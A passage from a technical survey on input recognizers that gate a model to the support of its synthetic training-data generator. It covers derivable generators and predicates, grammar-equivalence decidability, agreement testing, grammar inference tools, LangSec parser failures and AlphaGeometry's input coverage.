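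Their theorem guarantees completeness under two conditions. The first is a weaker form of completeness, which programmers can establish for a large program by establishing it for each part. The second is that the value the checker rebuilds as it works backward must equal the value it received. The swapped annotations break the second condition because the checker, given the tree with 7 on the left, rebuilds one with 7 on the right.

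A gate can also enforce agreement on each input by feeding the recovered choices into the forward generator and accepting only if the output is identical to the input. If the choices fully determine the generator's output, a match proves that the input is in the support, so even badly wrong annotations cannot cause a false accept.

No such safeguard exists for false rejects, which occur when a bigenerator is unsound, meaning that its predicate rejects some values its generator can produce. Xia, Orchard and Wang explain why soundness is harder to establish part by part. For example, an annotation that lets only true pass backward is correct for a generator that always returns true, but it makes a generator that returns true or false at random reject half of its own output.

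They consider this harmless in testing, where the result is a few discarded tests. A gate with the same fault would reject inputs that were in the model's training data. The developer therefore has to check for false rejects separately, for example with round-trip tests.

### From a predicate to a generator

A developer can also start with the gate and derive the generator from it. Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Constrained Random Generators*, present Palamedes, a library for the Lean proof assistant that does this. The programmer writes a predicate φ, and Palamedes searches for a generator g such that, for every value a,

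g can produce a if and only if φ(a) is true.

Palamedes builds each generator together with a proof that the generator's support is exactly the set of values satisfying φ, so φ can serve as an exact gate. Lean checks the proof. A bug in the search could therefore stop Palamedes from finding a generator, but it could not give the generator the wrong support.

The search matches the predicate's form against a list of rules. For "a = 1 or a = 2", it uses a rule for "or" and produces a generator that picks 1 or 2. For "i = j + 3 for some j that is 1 or 2", it generates j in the same way and then returns j + 3.

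Recursive predicates need another idea. Many of them are folds, which work through a data structure and reduce it to a single value. The reverse is an unfold, which starts from a value, called the seed, and grows a data structure. A fold that computes the length of a list starts with 0 at the end of the list and adds 1 for each element. To generate lists of length 2, the corresponding unfold starts with the seed 2 and follows two rules derived from the fold:

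1. It may stop only if the seed equals the fold's starting value, which is 0.
2. It may add an element and continue with a new seed b only if the fold's step would turn b back into the current seed, meaning that 1 + b equals the current seed.

The seeds are therefore 2, 1 and 0, and the list gets exactly two elements. The search tree predicate also passes a range down the tree, so Palamedes uses a more general version of these rules. The result is essentially the generator an expert would write.

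Goldstein and colleagues tested Palamedes on 32 predicates, including sorted lists, search trees and well-typed programs in a small language. Running on a laptop, it found generators for 30 of them, taking from about 40 milliseconds to 50 seconds, and solved 80% of the benchmarks in under three seconds. Only three of the generators, including those for two kinds of balanced tree, may need to backtrack to build valid values. Backtracking slows data generation but does not affect the gate, which only runs the predicate.

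Both failures were predicates about whether a list contains duplicates. This gap matters for synthetic data because the short-program generator described earlier needs the same condition to give each variable a new name.

Cobb, an earlier tool, also requires a partial sketch of the generator. It solved 13 of the 32 benchmarks from minimal sketches and 15 from nearly complete ones. After 20 person-hours of adaptation, it solved three more from each kind of sketch. It took 12 minutes on search trees from a minimal sketch. The comparison probably understates what Cobb can do, because nine of its failures were on very simple predicates, such as v = 2, and Goldstein and colleagues suspect a bug in their setup or in Cobb itself.

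QuickChick, a tool for the Rocq proof assistant, can derive both a generator and a checker from the same condition, which the programmer must write as an inductive relation, a list of rules that resembles a grammar. It produces generators almost instantly because it compiles the definition without searching. Conditions that constrain the same value may need extra work, and Goldstein and colleagues had to merge them by hand for ten benchmarks.

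Goldstein and Pierce had earlier used free generators to search for valid values during generation. Their algorithm tries each possible next choice on a sample of runs and favours the choices that most often lead to valid values. In one minute, it produced more than twice as many distinct valid values as simple trial and error on three of four benchmarks. It needs no proof search, but it repeats the search for valid values in every run.

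### Correct support, poor distribution

Palamedes guarantees only a generator's support, the set of values it can produce, and not how often it produces each one. Ng and colleagues point out that its generator for natural numbers returns 0 half of the time, 1 a quarter of the time, and so on. The probability of a number above 30 is 1 in 2³¹, or about one in two billion. A gate would correctly accept 31, even though it would almost certainly not have appeared in the model's training data.

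Programmers can edit the generator that Palamedes produces to improve its distribution or limit the size of its outputs, but a size limit can invalidate the proof. If they cap the generator at six operators but leave the predicate unchanged, the gate will wrongly accept inputs with more than six. Adding the cap to the predicate and running Palamedes again avoids this.

Ng and colleagues address distributions with Basalt, another Lean library. The same Basalt code can run as a sampler or describe the probability of each output mathematically. Programmers can use the description to prove, for example, that a feature appears with at least a given probability. For a gated model, such a proof could establish before training how well the training data covers some part of the support.

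A shared definition does not guarantee that the sampler and the description match, because Lean code can check which interpretation it is running under and behave differently in each. Ng and colleagues therefore prove the match for each generator. They applied Basalt to Cedar, a language for access policies, and to Strata, a language for program verification. They had language models write the generators for Strata.

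### Reversible grammars

Computational linguists developed two-way definitions long before these tools. A programmer can write a grammar as logical rules in the programming language Prolog, which can then use the same rules to search for a tree that fits a given sentence or a sentence that fits a given tree.

Grammatical Framework, which Aarne Ranta began developing in the late 1990s, is used for translation and other multilingual software. The developer defines a set of abstract trees and a printing rule for each kind of node, such as "print a subtraction as its left part, a minus sign and its right part", and the compiler derives a parser from these rules. For x − x − x, the parser returns both possible trees, (x − x) − x and x − (x − x). Grammatical Framework can also generate random trees, so one grammar could supply both the training data and the input gate.

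The software can derive a parser from the printing rules because they are deliberately limited. They can join, reorder and repeat pieces of text, and choose from a fixed set of forms, such as singular and plural, but they cannot run arbitrary code. The compiler turns them into an extension of multiple context-free grammars, so recognition still takes polynomial time. Conditions such as the ordering of numbers in a search tree usually still need checks written in code.

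Reflective generators and Palamedes, by contrast, can express the ordering condition, but they often work on trees, whereas users send text. Xia and colleagues use the same kind of annotations to build biparsers, which are single programs that both parse and print. A gate could use a biparser to turn the text into a tree and then run the reflective generator backward on the tree. Without the biparser, the gate might rely on a hand-written parser that disagrees with the generator's printing code, even if its check on trees is exact.

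### Generators that are hard to reverse

A two-step generator can produce a value *a* if its first step can produce some intermediate value *b* that its second step can turn into *a*. Running the generator backward means finding *b*. This is easy for search trees because the finished tree still contains the number and both subtrees, and `focus` extracts them.

Deriving the recognizer is harder if a step in the generator discards information. Suppose a generator rolls ten dice and prints only the total. No annotation can recover the individual rolls from the number 35. The gate could search the 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) possible sequences of rolls, but a programmer can replace the search with a test that the total is between 10 and 60. Finding such a shortcut requires understanding the particular step, and no practical shortcut is known for a cryptographic hash of a secret value.

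Backward runs can also branch. If a generator joins two expressions with an operator and returns plain text, the backward run must try each operator in the input as the join. Each parse tree corresponds to a different choice sequence, so a string with twenty minus signs has billions of possible sequences. The gate can accept a valid input as soon as it finds one sequence, but it must rule out every possibility before rejecting an invalid input. Storing the result for each substring, as CYK does, avoids most of the repeated work.

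Calls to external libraries cause a related problem. Suppose a generator draws expressions with at most two operators and passes them to a library function that multiplies out brackets. The function turns x × (x + x) into x × x + x × x, which has three operators. A gate that checked this output against the original rules would wrongly reject it. To reverse the call, the programmer would have to work out which expressions could produce each result, and a new version of the library might change the answer.

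Finally, these tools require the generator to be written in a particular form. Free and reflective generators are Haskell data structures, and Palamedes and Basalt work in Lean. A developer with a long Python script would have to rewrite it, though Ng and colleagues' experience with Strata suggests that language models can do much of the rewriting. A proof about the rewritten generator applies to the existing training data only if the generator has the same support as the original script. No tool can establish this for every script, because some scripts have undecidable supports.

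The developer can keep the original script if its random choices can be replaced with a list supplied from outside. A separate program, written by hand or by a language model, proposes choices for each input. The gate runs the script with those choices and accepts the input if the output matches it exactly. A faulty proposal program can cause false rejects but not false accepts, because the gate accepts only inputs that the script has just produced.

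## Tests of agreement between a generator and a separate recognizer

Often the generator is an ordinary program and someone writes the recognizer afterward, so nothing forces the two to agree.

### How the two drift apart

The table lists common mismatches for the arithmetic generator, which is capped at six operators. The rows about digits and numbers assume a version that also prints constants.

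| Source | Generator | Recognizer | Input that exposes it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth or length cap | Stops at six operators | Has no cap | Seven nested sines | False accept |
| Depth or length cap | Allows six operators | Allows fewer than six | Six nested sines | False reject |
| Whitespace | Prints one space on each side of an operator | Skips all whitespace | `x+x` | False accept |
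| Number formatting | Python prints 0.00001 as `1e-05` | Expects digits, a point and digits | `1e-05` | False reject |
| Character encoding | Prints the digits 0 to 9 | Uses Python's `\d`, which matches digits from any script | The Arabic-Indic digit ٣ | False accept |
| Character encoding | Prints the keyboard hyphen | Expects the typographic minus sign | `x - x` | False reject |
| Tokenization | Prints 3 minus −2 as `3--2` | Reads `--` as one token | `3--2` | False reject |
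| Filter left out | Discards expressions that are undefined everywhere | Checks only the grammar | log(x − x) | False accept |
| Later edit | Gains the function tan | Stays the same | tan(x) | False reject |
| Later edit | Loses the function √ | Stays the same | √(x) | False accept |

Most of these sources can cause either error. For example, a recognizer that accepts 0.50 when the generator always prints 0.5 makes a false accept. Users tend to report false rejects because they see a refusal, but false accepts are harder to notice because the model answers as usual.

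The gate has to match the version of the generator that produced the training data. If a developer adds tan to the generator after training the model, the gate should keep rejecting tan(x) until the developer trains a new model.

Using an existing parser does not avoid these problems. In *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing*, Bettscheider and Zeller (2025) found that a small JSON parser accepts `{true: infinity,}`, although the JSON standard requires keys to be strings and forbids both infinity as a value and trailing commas. In *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing*, Gopinath, Mathis and colleagues (2018) generated about a million test URLs with the help of a parser written in C. A Python URL parser rejected all of them because the C parser had allowed URLs without a prefix such as `http:`.

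### What an algorithm can decide about two grammars

Even if the generator and recognizer each come with a context-free grammar, no algorithm can determine for every pair of such grammars whether they define the same language. The proof can reuse the grammar from the proof that ambiguity is undecidable. In that grammar, U produces the left-hand strings of a Post correspondence problem and V produces the right-hand strings, each followed by markers for the chosen pairs.

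1. A pushdown automaton can recognize U's strings without guessing. It puts the digits on its stack, then removes the matching text as it reads each marker. The same holds for V.
2. Because such an automaton is deterministic, swapping its accepting and rejecting outcomes (after making sure it always reads the whole input) gives an automaton for all other strings. So the strings that U cannot produce have a context-free grammar, and so do the strings that V cannot produce.
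3. Joining these two grammars gives a grammar G that produces every string except those that both U and V produce. For the earlier example, G leaves out 101111110rppq.
4. G therefore produces all strings exactly when the correspondence problem has no solution. No algorithm can decide this, so none can decide whether a context-free grammar is universal, meaning that it produces every string over its alphabet.
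5. The grammar W → 0W | 1W | pW | qW | rW | ε produces every string over this alphabet. An algorithm for equivalence could compare G with W and so decide whether G is universal, which is impossible.

A program can still search for a difference by testing strings on both grammars in order of length. If the grammars differ, it eventually finds a string that only one accepts. If they agree, it runs forever, and no general formula gives a length at which it can safely stop.

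Equivalence is decidable, however, for deterministic pushdown automata, the machines behind LR parsers. Géraud Sénizergues proved this in 1997, settling a question that had been open since the 1960s. The proof did not lead to a practical tool, because the known bounds on the running time are enormous.

Inclusion remains undecidable even for deterministic pushdown automata. These automata can recognize both U and the complement of V, and U is contained in that complement exactly when the correspondence problem has no solution. So an algorithm can in principle confirm that an LR gate is exact for an LR generator, but no algorithm can always tell whether an inexact gate is free of false accepts.

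Simpler recognizers are easier to compare. To compare two finite automata with m and n states, a program explores the pairs of states they can reach on the same input, at most m·n in total, and looks for a pair in which only one automaton accepts. Much the same method works for pushdown automata if each token alone determines whether the automaton adds to the stack, removes from it or leaves it unchanged. The fully bracketed arithmetic generator meets this condition because only brackets affect the stack, so a developer who wants to prove agreement has a good reason to print every bracket.

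None of these methods applies directly to a generator written as arbitrary code. Someone must first write a grammar for the generator, and that grammar can be wrong in the same ways as the gate. Most developers will have to rely on tests.

### Parsing the generator's own samples

The simplest test runs the generator many times and passes each output to the recognizer. Every rejection is a false reject, because the generator produced the string. The test cannot find false accepts, so a recognizer that accepts everything passes it.

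Let p be the probability that the gate rejects a fresh sample. All n independent samples pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this probability is 5%. For 10,000 samples,

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

A run of 10,000 samples without a failure bounds the false-reject rate at about 0.03%. For n samples without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples.

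The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the generator's distribution. Suppose one in 50,000 generated expressions contains a constant so small that Python prints it in scientific notation, which the gate rejects. A test with 10,000 samples has an 82% chance of missing the fault. If half of the users' expressions contain such constants, a gate that passed the test will reject half of their inputs, even though the bound is correct.

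Testers can reduce this risk by raising the probability of rare choices or by covering combinations systematically. *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage* (Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, 2023) defines k-path coverage for this purpose. With k = 1, the tests include every symbol of the grammar. With k = 2, they include every symbol below each of its possible parents, and higher values of k cover longer chains. For the arithmetic generator, a similar test could include all 25 ways to put one function directly inside another and all 125 ways to nest three.

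The test should read the strings from the file on which the model trained, because a test on strings from the generator's memory could miss encoding or whitespace mismatches introduced when the program writes the file. Running the gate on the whole training set also takes little compute, and any rejection there is certainly an error. Repeated tests need new random seeds. After fixing a fault, the tester needs a fresh sample to claim the 0.03% bound, because the corrected gate will pass the cases that guided the correction.

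### Looking for false accepts

To find a false accept, a tester needs a string that the recognizer accepts and a way to show that the generator cannot produce it. Showing this is awkward because the generator only outputs strings and does not check whether it could produce a given one. The tester can look for the string in a full list of the generator's possible outputs, search for random choices that would produce it, or examine it by hand.

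If the recognizer is a grammar, the tester can run it as a generator to get strings it accepts. If every choice is equally likely, about 29% of the strings from the four arithmetic rules have more than six operators, so a few samples are likely to reveal a missing operator cap. The string log(x − x) comes up once in 1,620 draws, so a missing filter takes longer to find. Sampling would miss a false accept that the grammar produces only once in a billion draws.

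This test is especially useful for borrowed grammars, because grammars written for parsing often accept far too many strings. Steinhöfel and Zeller (2022) produced 10,000 strings from a context-free grammar for XML, a format in which each opening tag needs a closing tag with the same name. Only one contained a matching pair. A gate built from that grammar would accept the other 9,999 even if the data generator always matched its tags.

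Testers can also alter valid inputs. The string x × sin(x + x) has eight tokens, and the arithmetic grammar has twelve distinct tokens, so there are 88 ways to replace one token and eight ways to delete one. Only ten of these 96 changes give a string that the grammar allows, and all ten swap one operator or function for another. An exact gate must reject the other 86. For example, deleting sin gives x × (x + x), which a gate built from an ordinary calculator grammar would accept, although the generator never produces brackets without a function.

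In *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers*, Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson point out that even a parser designed to follow a grammar strictly may have vulnerabilities triggered only by slightly invalid inputs. A tester can produce many such inputs by changing a rule of the grammar. For example, changing f(E) to f(E E) gives strings such as sin(x x), which the gate should reject.

Testing an inferred grammar only with small changes to valid inputs can make it look more accurate than it is. Crucio's developers measured the precision of their grammar inference tool by replacing one part of a valid program with text generated from the inferred grammar. *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (Arefin, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with generating whole programs from the same grammar. For C, 65% of the altered programs were valid,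 but only 2% of the fully generated ones were. For Java, the figures were 75% and 5%. The unchanged part of each altered program had hidden most of the grammar's faults, so a gate needs both kinds of test.

Differential testing runs two recognizers on the same inputs and reports every disagreement. A developer might compare a fast handwritten gate with a slower Earley parser built from a written grammar. The inputs can be arbitrary, and the tester has to consult the generator only when the recognizers disagree. The method misses errors that the recognizers share. For example, both will accept log(x − x) if they were written from a description that omitted the filter.

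### Exhaustive comparison on the arithmetic generator

A tester can check every short string. The table shows how many sequences of the twelve tokens there are up to a given length, and how many of them the four rules accept.

| Maximum length | Token sequences | Strings the rules accept | Mismatch that first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,257,436 | 86 | The missing filter, at log(x − x) |
| 7 | 39,089,244 | 175 | |
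| 15 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1,056,185 | The missing cap, at eight x's joined by seven operators |
| 19 | about 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 82,341,675 | |

If the recognizer is handwritten code, the tester may have to run it on every sequence. At a million sequences per second, checking every sequence of up to seven tokens takes 39 seconds, but checking every sequence of up to 15 takes over 500 years. The test would not detect the missing cap, because the shortest string with seven operators has 15 tokens. A recognizer that reads from left to right and stops at the first impossible token makes the search much faster, because the tester can skip every other sequence that begins the same way.

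If the recognizer is a grammar, the tester needs to list only the strings it accepts. There are about a million of these with up to 15 tokens. Exactly 16,384 of them exceed the six-operator cap, because they have seven operators and each can be any of four. To list the generator's strings, the tester builds every tree with at most six operators, runs the filter on each and prints those that pass. Any string on only one of the two lists is an error, and the list it appears on shows which kind.

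The comparison can be complete for this generator because no expression with six operators or fewer has more than 19 tokens. The tester needs to compare only the 82 million strings up to that length with the output of the generator's 12.6 million trees. If the lists match and the recognizer rejects everything longer, the gate is exact at the token level. Errors in whitespace or encoding could remain because the comparison does not cover individual characters. For a generator with no limit on length, agreement up to 19 tokens would be good evidence but would not prove anything about longer strings.

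### Inferring a grammar from samples

Software testers often want a grammar for a program that came without one, so they have built tools to infer it. Experiments with these tools give some idea of how accurate an automatically inferred recognizer would be.

*Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (Bastani, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) defines the two usual measures. Precision is the probability that a random string from the inferred grammar is valid, and recall is the probability that the inferred grammar accepts a random valid string. For a gate, one minus precision is the share of false accepts among strings sampled from the gate's grammar, and one minus recall is the false-reject rate. Many studies combine the two measures in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

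The tool GLADE treats the program as a black box. It needs a few valid inputs and the ability to run the program on new ones to see whether it reports an error. Given the input `<a>hi</a>`, GLADE first guesses that the whole text can repeat. It tests the empty string and `<a>hi</a><a>hi</a>`, and the program accepts both. Through further guesses, GLADE infers that any sequence of h's and i's can appear between the tags, and then that tagged text can appear there too, which makes the grammar recursive. GLADE tests only a few strings after each guess, although the guess may add infinitely many to the language, so it can accept a wrong guess.

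GLADE's developers reported F1 scores of 0.90 and higher in 2017. For *Synthesizing Input Grammars* (2022), Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller spent about six person-months reimplementing the algorithm from its published description and obtained much lower scores. They found the original scores overly optimistic and, in some cases, based on the wrong language. Some of the inferred grammars took up megabytes because they mostly listed individual inputs. A gate built from such a grammar would resemble a lookup in the training set and reject most new inputs.

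Arefin, Arefin and colleagues found many duplicates in the replication's test sets, which had 1,000 valid programs per language. In a language called ints, 515 of the tests consisted of the single character 0, so a grammar that accepted only that string would score 51.5% recall. The MySQL set had only 305 different programs, and 287 of the 1,000 were empty. Testers who check a gate on generator samples should count distinct strings, because a generator that often repeats one string will make a poor gate look good if the gate accepts that string.

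Black-box tools have improved since GLADE. Arvada, the tool in *Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars* (2021), starts from flat parse trees and repeatedly groups neighbouring symbols. It keeps a group if the program still accepts the strings produced by swapping that group with another part. On average it had 4.98 times GLADE's recall and 0.96 times its precision. NatGI, the tool in *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (Arefin, Rahman and Csallner, 2025), added a language model that suggests which symbols to group. It averaged an F1 score of 57% on Lua, C and MySQL, compared with 32% for TreeVada, the best earlier tool.

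These scores may also be too high, because the study reused earlier test sets that contained duplicates. In 2026, Arefin, Arefin and colleagues generated new tests without duplicates, and TreeVada scored 6% on Lua, 4% on C and 17% on MySQL. The sample programs changed too, so the duplicates may not explain the whole drop. Their new tool, XVADA, averaged 88% on ten small languages and 47% on seven larger ones. On Java it reached 84% precision and 62% recall. A gate with that recall would refuse 38% of the valid programs in the test set.

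### Inferring a grammar from code

Other tools look inside the program. *Inferring Input Grammars from Dynamic Control Flow* (Gopinath, Mathis and Zeller, 2019) introduced Mimid, which runs a parser on sample inputs, records which functions read each character, and assigns the character to the last one that read it. Parsers of the kind Mimid handles usually have one function for each kind of phrase, so function names can serve as nonterminals. On the input 9+3/4, for example, the digits belong to `parse_num`, which runs inside `parse_expr`, and the resulting tree has the same nesting. Mimid tests which parts of the trees it can exchange without making the input invalid, then combines the trees from many inputs into a grammar.

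One of Mimid's mistakes involved a parser for mathematical expressions, much like the running example. The parser looked up one-letter constants and function names such as exp in the same place. Some letters in the function names could be exchanged with constants, and Mimid wrongly generalized this to all of them. Its grammar then produced names such as eep, which the parser rejected but a gate using that grammar would falsely accept.

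Bettscheider and Zeller's tool, Stalagmite, needs no sample inputs. It explores the parser's code symbolically, working out which characters would lead along each path instead of running the parser on particular inputs. To keep the number of paths finite, it follows only a few rounds of each loop and a few levels of recursion, then assumes the pattern continues without limit. The first grammar this produces is often too loose. For Tiny-C, a small subset of C, only 15.7% of the strings it generated were valid, partly because it allowed assignments to numbers, such as `5 = 1;`.

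Stalagmite generates about 1,000 strings from its grammar, runs the parser on them and tightens the rules that produced the rejected ones. This raised precision for Tiny-C to 99.6%. Bettscheider and Zeller report that precision and recall both exceeded 99% for seven of nine parsers. For the largest parser, the JavaScript interpreter mjs, which has more than 16,000 lines of code, precision was only 65%. Tightening the rules for mjs also lowered recall from 100% to 84.4%, because one correction excluded valid inputs.

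The results below are not directly comparable because the tools were tested on different languages. Ranges in the table cover individual parsers, and the other figures are averages.

| Tool | What it uses | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVADA | Samples and yes-or-no answers | Ten small languages | 92% | 87% |
| XVADA | Samples and yes-or-no answers | Seven larger languages | 63% | 43% |
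| NatGI | Samples, yes-or-no answers and a language model | Lua, C and MySQL | 50% | 72% |
| Mimid | Samples and the running parser | Nine parsers | 87.5–100% | 80.6–100% |
| Stalagmite | The parser's code and yes-or-no answers | Nine parsers | 65–100% | 81.2–100% |

These figures also depend on how the testers drew their samples. Bettscheider and Zeller (2026), in *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?*, found that the usual sampling method favours short inputs. When they covered combinations of grammar elements systematically, the precision of Arvada's grammar for Tiny-C fell from 75% for single elements to 46% for chains of five. Mimid and Stalagmite did better, though complex parsers such as mjs were still difficult.

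### Recovering a recognizer from generator code

All of these tools work with parsers, so none of their scores directly measures how well a grammar can be recovered from a generator. The generator's code should be easier to use in one respect. A function that prints an expression corresponds to a nonterminal, much as a parser's function does. Its print statements show which text belongs to that nonterminal, so a tool would not have to guess which function consumed a character.

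Checking the result is harder. With a parser, the tool can test whether any proposed string is valid, and Stalagmite used such tests to raise its precision for Tiny-C. A generator supplies unlimited valid strings, which are enough to estimate recall, but it does not identify invalid ones. The tool would need a substitute for the parser, such as an exhaustive list of short outputs or a search for generator choices that produce the proposed string.

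Even the better scores are too low for an exact gate. At 99.2% precision, which Stalagmite reached for one JSON parser, about one sampled string in 125 is a false accept. The method would also miss some of the generator's limits. A tool that follows a few levels of recursion and then assumes unlimited nesting would recover the four arithmetic rules but not the six-operator cap. It would not recover the filter that removes log(x − x) either, because that filter depends on what an expression computes, not on how the generator prints it. The developer would have to add the cap and the filter by hand and then test the gate for false accepts.

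## Observed failures of input recognizers in deployed systems

Public reports of security flaws describe what happens when deployed software recognizes its inputs badly. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) sorts such flaws into seven classes, each named after the design error behind it.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | Checks sit inside code that already acts on the input | A web framework let attackers reach files outside the permitted folder |
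| Non-minimalist input handling | The input-handling code has more computing power than the language needs | A search engine let users write query scripts in a general-purpose programming language |
| Overly complex input language | The language is not deterministic context-free, so comparing two parsers may be impossible | Commands in a bitmap image made Adobe Reader write outside the picture's memory |
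| Differing interpretations | Two parsers treat the same input differently | Android verified one set of files and installed another |
| Incomplete specification | The specification leaves the status of some inputs open | A protocol did not settle when part of a key may travel unencrypted |
| Overloaded field | One field serves two purposes | A key number in a clock protocol could also mean "no authentication" |
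| Permissive processing | The program works on input that it should reject | Heartbleed |

Momot and colleagues then applied the error classes to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They read the report on each of the 47 vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 and judged that a design free of these errors would have prevented 35. They attributed 13 of those mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. Most of the remaining 12 vulnerabilities concerned cryptography or the timing of parallel operations.

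The people who proposed the taxonomy made these judgments, which cover only reported flaws, so the survey gives no failure rate per parser or per input. The software was also handwritten, so the incidents show how recognizers fail but not how a trained model responds to the inputs they let through.

Poll points out in *LangSec revisited* that the taxonomy leaves out many flaws in which a program forwards a malicious input to a second system. The second system, often a database, parses the input correctly and carries out a command that the attacker should not have been able to give. An exact gate offers no protection against these flaws. If a generator produces database queries, its support may well include a query that deletes a table, and the gate would accept it.

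### Checks spread through the processing code

The flaw in the first row of the table affected Rails, a framework for building websites. Two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", and a developer had forgotten to filter them out. No part of the program defined a valid path, so the only check was the operating system's kernel, which had no information about which files should stay private. A recognizer that ran first and allowed only listed file names would have stopped the attack.

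*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar flaw in a Thales communications module. The module compared each requested path with a list of forbidden ones and assumed that paths contained only single slashes. When attackers typed two slashes, the path no longer matched the list, but later code ignored the extra slash and opened the forbidden file. The module had checked for known bad inputs instead of checking whether each input belonged to a language of good ones.

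Even a separate recognizer is hard to trust if nobody can compare it with a grammar. The web server Nginx reads part of its input with a handwritten finite automaton that has 272 single-character cases in about 2,300 lines. Momot and colleagues report that a length error in this code went unnoticed for over ten years, although programmers had understood a very similar error in another web server since 2002.

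A gate in front of a model avoids shotgun parsing at first, because the model is a separate program that starts only after the gate accepts the input. Later changes can bring the problem back. Suppose a developer adds code after the gate that cuts inputs to six tokens. The gate accepts x × sin(x + x), but the model receives x × sin(x +, which no recognizer has approved.

### Two parsers for one input

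Android apps are distributed as digitally signed ZIP archives. The Master Key flaws arose because the Java program that verified the signature and the C++ program that installed the app read the archive's contents differently. Attackers could therefore build an archive for which the verifier correctly approved the harmless contents it read, but the installer used harmful ones. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both steps.

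Website certificates had the same weakness. A certificate authority checks that an applicant owns a domain name and then signs a certificate for that name. In 2009, Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson demonstrated more than 20 differences in how software libraries parsed certificates. An attacker could submit a name that the authority's library parsed as an obscure domain and a browser's library parsed as a valuable one, such as a bank's. The browser would then trust the attacker's site.

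A more recent case, Psychic Paper, became public in May 2020. Apple's iOS used at least four parsers for XML, the format in which an app lists its permissions. Ali and colleagues explain that three of them handled two slightly malformed comment markers differently. One parser could skip a list of permissions as a comment while another read it, so an app could grant itself access that Apple had never approved.

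Such cases are probably more common than the reports suggest. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, a co-founder of LangSec, said that testers did not yet have effective ways to search for parser differentials with random inputs and were much better equipped to find memory errors.

In a grammar gate, the recognizer checks the input before the model receives it through a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. A recognizer that skips spaces treats `x+x` and `x + x` alike, but the tokenizer may encode them differently. The developer can prevent this mismatch by running the recognizer on the token sequence the model will receive.

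### Processing and repairing invalid input

Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a flaw in how OpenSSL answered a message that tests whether a connection is still alive. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the server sends the data back. Attackers sent a little data but stated a large length. OpenSSL copied the stated number of bytes, so its reply also contained whatever lay next to the data in the server's memory, which could include passwords and keys.

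In gate terms, this was a false accept. The message had the right fields in the right order, but its stated length did not match its actual length. Checking the length means comparing two parts of the input, as the check for declared variables does in the short-program example.

Programmers often accepted bad input deliberately, following the robustness principle, an old rule of internet engineering to "be liberal in what you accept". Momot and colleagues want programs to be definite about what they accept and advise against repairing invalid input. They argue that PDF and Flash became the top attack formats because their parsers try to correct faulty files. Attackers can use the correction as a step in the attack, and a separate checker cannot identify which malformed files are dangerous.

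Poll gives an example from the web language PHP, which had a setting that put a backslash before certain characters in all incoming data. The right treatment depends on where the data will go, which is often unknown when the data arrives. PHP's developers removed the setting in 2012.

A gate that repaired inputs would have to guess what the user meant. The string sin(x + x × x lacks a closing bracket. Adding one could give sin(x) + x × x, sin(x + x) × x or sin(x + x × x), and all three are in the arithmetic generator's language. If the gate guessed wrong, the model could answer the repaired string correctly and still mislead the user.

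When a program has to support a client that keeps sending invalid messages, Momot and colleagues recommend amending the specification to include those messages. Amending a gate's grammar in the same way would only add false accepts unless the developer also changed the generator and retrained the model.

### When the official grammar is wrong

A program can check every input against the published format and still fail if the format itself is wrong. Ali and colleagues reviewed ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 and placed several under the heading "The Official Grammar Is Wrong".

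One failure involved a photograph that disabled some Android phones when the owner set it as the background. The file was a valid image. While converting its colours, the phone computed a brightness value too large for the program to handle and restarted. It then loaded the same background and restarted again. Another involved SigRed, a 17-year-old flaw in Microsoft's software for looking up internet addresses. The program stored the length of a record as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 65,535. Attackers could use compression to build a valid record longer than that, which the program then copied into a space too small for it.

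In both cases, the input conformed to the specification, but the code handled only part of what the specification allowed. The fix for the Dartmouth cases is to remove strings from the grammar or repair the code behind it, and Ali and colleagues suggest removal where the troublesome inputs have no legitimate use. Momot and colleagues discuss a different problem, in which faulty clients send real traffic that departs from the specification, and this is a reason to add strings to the grammar.

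The code that produced the training data defines which inputs are valid, since generated data has no official specification that takes precedence over it. If a bug made the generator print `cso` instead of `cos` one time in a thousand, a network engineer would call the result invalid, but an exact gate must accept it because the model trained on it. A written description of the generator can't replace the code because it can be incomplete or wrong, as the two descriptions of the six-operator cap illustrate.

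A model may still handle some strings in the support badly, even behind an exact recognizer. An engineer could read the phone's colour conversion code to work out which pixels cause trouble. A trained model has no comparable code, so the developer would have to find its weak areas by measuring its answers.

### Coverage of olympiad geometry

Security reports rarely include refused inputs because these do no damage. Evidence about the drawbacks of refusing inputs comes from systems with a fixed input language whose developers counted what the language could not express.

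AlphaGeometry is the closest of these to a gated model. Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained its language model from scratch on 100 million program-generated theorems and proofs (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024). The model outputs extra points to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine derives the proof. Problems must be written in a small formal language with statements such as "these three points lie on a line".

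Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leaving out combinatorial problems, they could express 75% of the geometry problems since 2000, which gave 30 test problems. *Newclid* (2024) traces these to 27 contest problems, three of which Trinh and colleagues had split in two.

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used a broader set, all 45 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they formalized as 50 problems. The original language covers 66% of these. Adding linear equations of angles and distances, moving points, and questions whose answer is a value raised coverage to 88%. The counts below follow from these figures.

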